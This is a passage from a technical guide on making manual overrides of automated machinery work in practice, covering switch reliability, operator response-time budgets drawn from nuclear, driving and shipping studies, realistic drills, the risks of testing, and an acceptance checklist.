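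Adding a third switch barely reduces the risk, but halving the number of failures that disable both switches at once nearly halves it. Testing the two switches six months apart reduces the risk by about as much at no extra cost, because either test can reveal a shared fault. This works only if a technician who finds one switch dead immediately checks the other.

Switches can fail together when they share a power supply, sit in the same damp cabinet or come from the same faulty batch. For reactors, the NRC (2024) requires manual controls and displays in the main control room that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. They don't have to be hardwired, so designers can use any technology that is different enough from the digital system.

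The formula also assumes the test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test checks the button and its wiring but not whether the relay can interrupt the motor's full current. Suppose also that it therefore misses a fifth of the failures. If nobody runs a full test for ten years, the average chance of failure is about 0.018, twice as high as with one full test a year. A proper test starts with a person pressing the button and ends with the actuator stopping under its normal load.

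### Adding up the time a person needs

Even if the switch works, someone also has to operate it in time. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, reach the control and act. The designer estimates how long each step takes and compares the total with the time available before the hazard causes harm.

Suppose a faulty controller is overfilling a tank, which will overflow in 20 minutes.

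| Step | Typical operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 min | 4 min |
| Understand that the controller is wrong | 2 min | 4 min |
| Decide to stop the pump | 1 min | 2 min |
| Reach the pump | 5 min | 7 min |
| Switch it off and check that it has stopped | 1 min | 2 min |
| Total | 10 min | 19 min |

Both operators stop the pump in time, but if the slow one goes to the wrong pump first and loses four minutes, the tank overflows. An operator is unlikely to be slow at every step on an ordinary day, but a dark, noisy site at 3 a.m. can delay all five steps. A stop switch beside the operator's desk would remove the walk and cut the slow operator's total to 12 minutes. This would save more time than faster decisions could.

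The NRC (2016) has a method for checking manual actions that a reactor's safety analysis relies on. The plant calculates the time available from how the reactor would behave and separately estimates the time required from a written sequence of steps. It then adds a margin, which can be the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the two times are less than 30 minutes apart, the NRC examines the case more closely and expects the plant to check its estimate by at least two methods.

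Later, every crew performs the action in a simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If the crews can't meet the limit, the NRC says the plant should consider automating the action.

A similar rule can determine whether an operator may leave the controls. According to *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, the automation must be able to give a warning time longer than the operator's maximum response time.

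### How long drivers take

Researchers have studied takeovers most often in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

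The average response time across studies was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer, so a system designed around the average gives the slower drivers too little time.

A single laboratory experiment can make the spread look small. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a mean of 3.12 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds for 30 people in a simulator. Two standard deviations above that mean is about 4.4 seconds, which would be a poor limit for the public.

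The driver also needs time after the first input. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had 57 people do a memory task in a driving simulator while the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, it signalled them to take over, and they had to change lanes to avoid the crash. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different memory tasks.

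No drivers crashed, but most wanted more than 7 seconds to take over. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision. They performed best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left before the obstacle after taking control, and more time helped little. If a driver takes 2.72 seconds to respond and then has another 6, the car must warn them about 240 metres before the obstacle.

These drivers had practised for ten minutes and knew that a request would come within a minute of the automation starting. A driver who has gone months without a request would probably be slower. But drivers given much more warning may treat the request as a false alarm.

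Recordings from real roads show that danger can continue after a driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

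This shows that the time budget has to run until the machine is out of danger, because brakes need time to work after the driver presses the pedal. It doesn't show that taking over made things worse. Drivers often intervened because the gap was already shrinking, and nobody knows what the system would have done if they had left it on.

In the tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver who relied on that warning would almost certainly respond too late.

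### Operators who are elsewhere, busy or asleep

For a ship or a power station, reaching the controls can take longer than any other step. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand an emergency well enough to act. The average answer was 2.9 minutes and the longest was 10. At 18 knots, a ship travels 1.6 kilometres in 2.9 minutes and 5.6 kilometres in 10.

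The figures are only a rough guide because the masters estimated them from memory. They recalled having about 8 minutes on average in their most stressful emergencies, so someone who needed 10 would have been too late. They also rated a briefing from the officer on watch as more useful than the bridge alarms. An automated ship with nobody on watch would need a display to replace that briefing, showing what has happened, what the system has already tried and how much time is left.

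An operator at a remote console doesn't have to walk anywhere but may be supervising several machines. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people each had to intervene on simulated ships, with either 20 or 60 seconds to act. They did worse with three ships than with one, with less time, and without software to help them decide. A company that tests its operators with one vehicle each therefore hasn't shown that they can handle three.

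Night-shift and on-call staff may have to take over just after waking. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people sleep in a simulated self-driving car, then woke them with 30 seconds to take over. The drivers made more errors after deeper sleep than when they had been awake. They had slept only about four hours the night before, which may have made the effect stronger. The researchers recommend time to recover between waking and taking over, and aviation guidelines allow pilots 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. If a plant relies on waking someone, its time budget needs to include this recovery time.

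### Does practice help?

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the work they understand and leave people the rest, including rare emergencies. As the automation gets better, people get less practice at handling its failures. They may also lose situation awareness, which is knowing what the machine is doing and what it will do next. An operator who has only watched a screen for six hours has to regain that awareness before they can intervene usefully.

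Cook, Simpson and colleagues argue in *Three laws good* that designers keep repeating this mistake. Companies cut staff when they automate, so fewer people are available for the harder work that remains. Designers also play down manual control because it takes up few operating hours, even though those hours tend to be the most dangerous.

The FAA standard requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, because less involvement can slow people's responses and erode their skills over time. Operators can, for example, run the machine by hand for part of a normal shift, when mistakes are easy to correct.

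There is less evidence that practice helps than this advice suggests. Among the ship's masters, years of experience were almost uncorrelated with how quickly they thought they could take over (−0.007). In the remote-ship experiment, trained navigators did no better overall than people who played video games. Thirty minutes of passive watching bored participants more than five minutes did, but affected their performance only slightly. Half an hour, though, is much shorter than a night shift and too short to measure how skills fade over months.

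Neither study tested whether repeatedly practicing a particular takeover makes people better at it, but the results suggest that general experience is a poor substitute for such practice. Similarly, the commander at the time of the Mir collision was experienced in space but had too little recent simulator practice.

A company can find the right drill interval for its own staff by drilling half its operators every three months and half every six, then comparing their times and mistakes. If the six-month group is still comfortably within the time budget, there is little reason to drill more often. If not, the company has good evidence for paying for more drills.

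### Making a drill realistic

US agencies advise plants to practise manual operation and routinely test backups, standby systems and the ability to run cut off from other networks, according to CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025). But a drill can be too easy. People who know the date have read the procedure that morning and are standing near the switch. A realistic drill has four features:

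- It is unannounced. Staff know that a drill will happen this quarter, but not when. The clock starts with the first symptom, so the result includes the time they take to notice.
- The automation is really off. If it keeps making small corrections in the background, operators will think they are better at manual control than they are.
- The machine is under load. A handwheel that turns easily on an empty pipe may not move at full pressure.
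- Communications are down. The crew get no help from the control room, the supplier or the internet, and have to use the paper instructions.

New operators should start with announced drills that introduce one difficulty at a time, because failing an impossible exercise teaches them little.

Even a good drill leaves out some causes of delay. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* lists several that a demonstration may not include, such as locked doors, a stiff handwheel, smoke, noise and fire hoses blocking the way. Staff may also have to put on breathing apparatus, or may be at the far end of the site when the fire starts. The NRC therefore wants extra time allowed for the action even when a demonstration succeeds.

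An unannounced drill can be dangerous because someone may run down wet stairs or mistake a real alarm for part of the exercise. One person should stay out of the exercise to lead it, watch the machine and be ready to restore the automation. Everyone should know a code word that means the emergency is real and the drill is over.

A few successful drills are also weak evidence that people can use the override reliably. If 20 out of 20 drills succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 86% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). A company would need 59 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 95%. A switch that fails once in 114 demands may therefore be far more reliable than drills have shown its user to be.

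Few sites can run 59 drills a year, so sites should also record how long each step took. Finishing with ten minutes to spare is much stronger evidence than finishing with ten seconds to spare.

### When the test itself is a risk

Testing an override on a running machine can cause the accident the override is meant to prevent. A pump may not restart, or a technician may leave the switch in the wrong position afterwards. More frequent tests find faults sooner but create more chances to cause an accident.

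Suppose the override uses the single switch from the first calculation. Someone needs it once in ten years, and a failure then causes a loss of 10,000 units. Suppose also that one test in 100 upsets the plant. The table gives the expected yearly loss from failed overrides and upsets combined.

| Full tests | If an upset costs 10 units | If an upset costs 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8.9 | 18.8 |
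| Monthly | 1.9 | 121 |
| Weekly | 5.4 | 520 |

If upsets cause little loss, monthly testing is best. If they cause large losses, the plant should run the full test once a year, during a planned shutdown or a quiet period with backup equipment ready, and run partial tests in between. Adding a monthly test that finds 80% of faults to the yearly full test reduces the chance of failure from 0.0088 to about 0.0023.

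Practising in a simulator doesn't put the machine at risk, and it is the only sensible way to rehearse many emergencies. Simulators are better for practising diagnosis and decisions than physical effort. Boeing's 737 MAX simulator, for example, had unrealistic hand wheel forces. For work outside the control room, the NRC requires trials on the real equipment or an accurate copy. If operators can't turn a valve while the plant is running, they can still time the walk to it, then measure the force needed to turn its handwheel at the next shutdown.

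After any test, a second person should check that every switch, key and jumper is back in its normal position. The tester should finish by confirming that the override is available again.

### An acceptance checklist

An assessor should ask for test records, including those of failures, and not rely on drawings. The testers should be independent of the designers, who may unconsciously avoid the conditions that their design handles badly.

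| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy an assessor |
|---|---|
| The machine reaches its safe state in every phase of operation | Recorded stops at the highest speed and load, on the worst surface or slope, with the controller shut down |
| The switch disconnects the automation but leaves the person a usable control | A test in which each source of commands tries to move the actuator, with the switch in each position |
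| Manual control survives the faults that would make someone use it | A list of everything the two systems share, and a test with the main computer, network and power supply off |
| The switch works when someone needs it | Failure data, the calculated chance of failure including shared failures, and a log of full tests |
| A person can act in time | A time budget with a source for each figure, and timed trials in which the slowest crew still has the required margin |
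| The control is not too heavy | The force measured at the worst load, compared with what the weakest authorised operator can apply |
| The crew can manage without outside help | A drill with telephones, data links and remote support off, using only the paper instructions |
| The right people can reach the control, and others can't misuse it | A timed night-time visit that includes finding the key, and an attempt by someone without authorisation |
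| Staff keep the skill | Drill results for every operator, including those who have gone longest without practice |
| The automation cannot return with the fault still present | A test that tries to reconnect it while the original fault is still there |
| The override still works after changes | A list of changes to equipment, software, procedures and staffing, with the repeat test for each |

The NRC expects a plant to keep monitoring its operators' performance and to protect the relevant steps in its procedures from accidental edits, but it does not expect the plant to repeat the full set of trials on a schedule. A smaller company can do the same by naming one person who must approve any change that affects the override and decide which tests to repeat.
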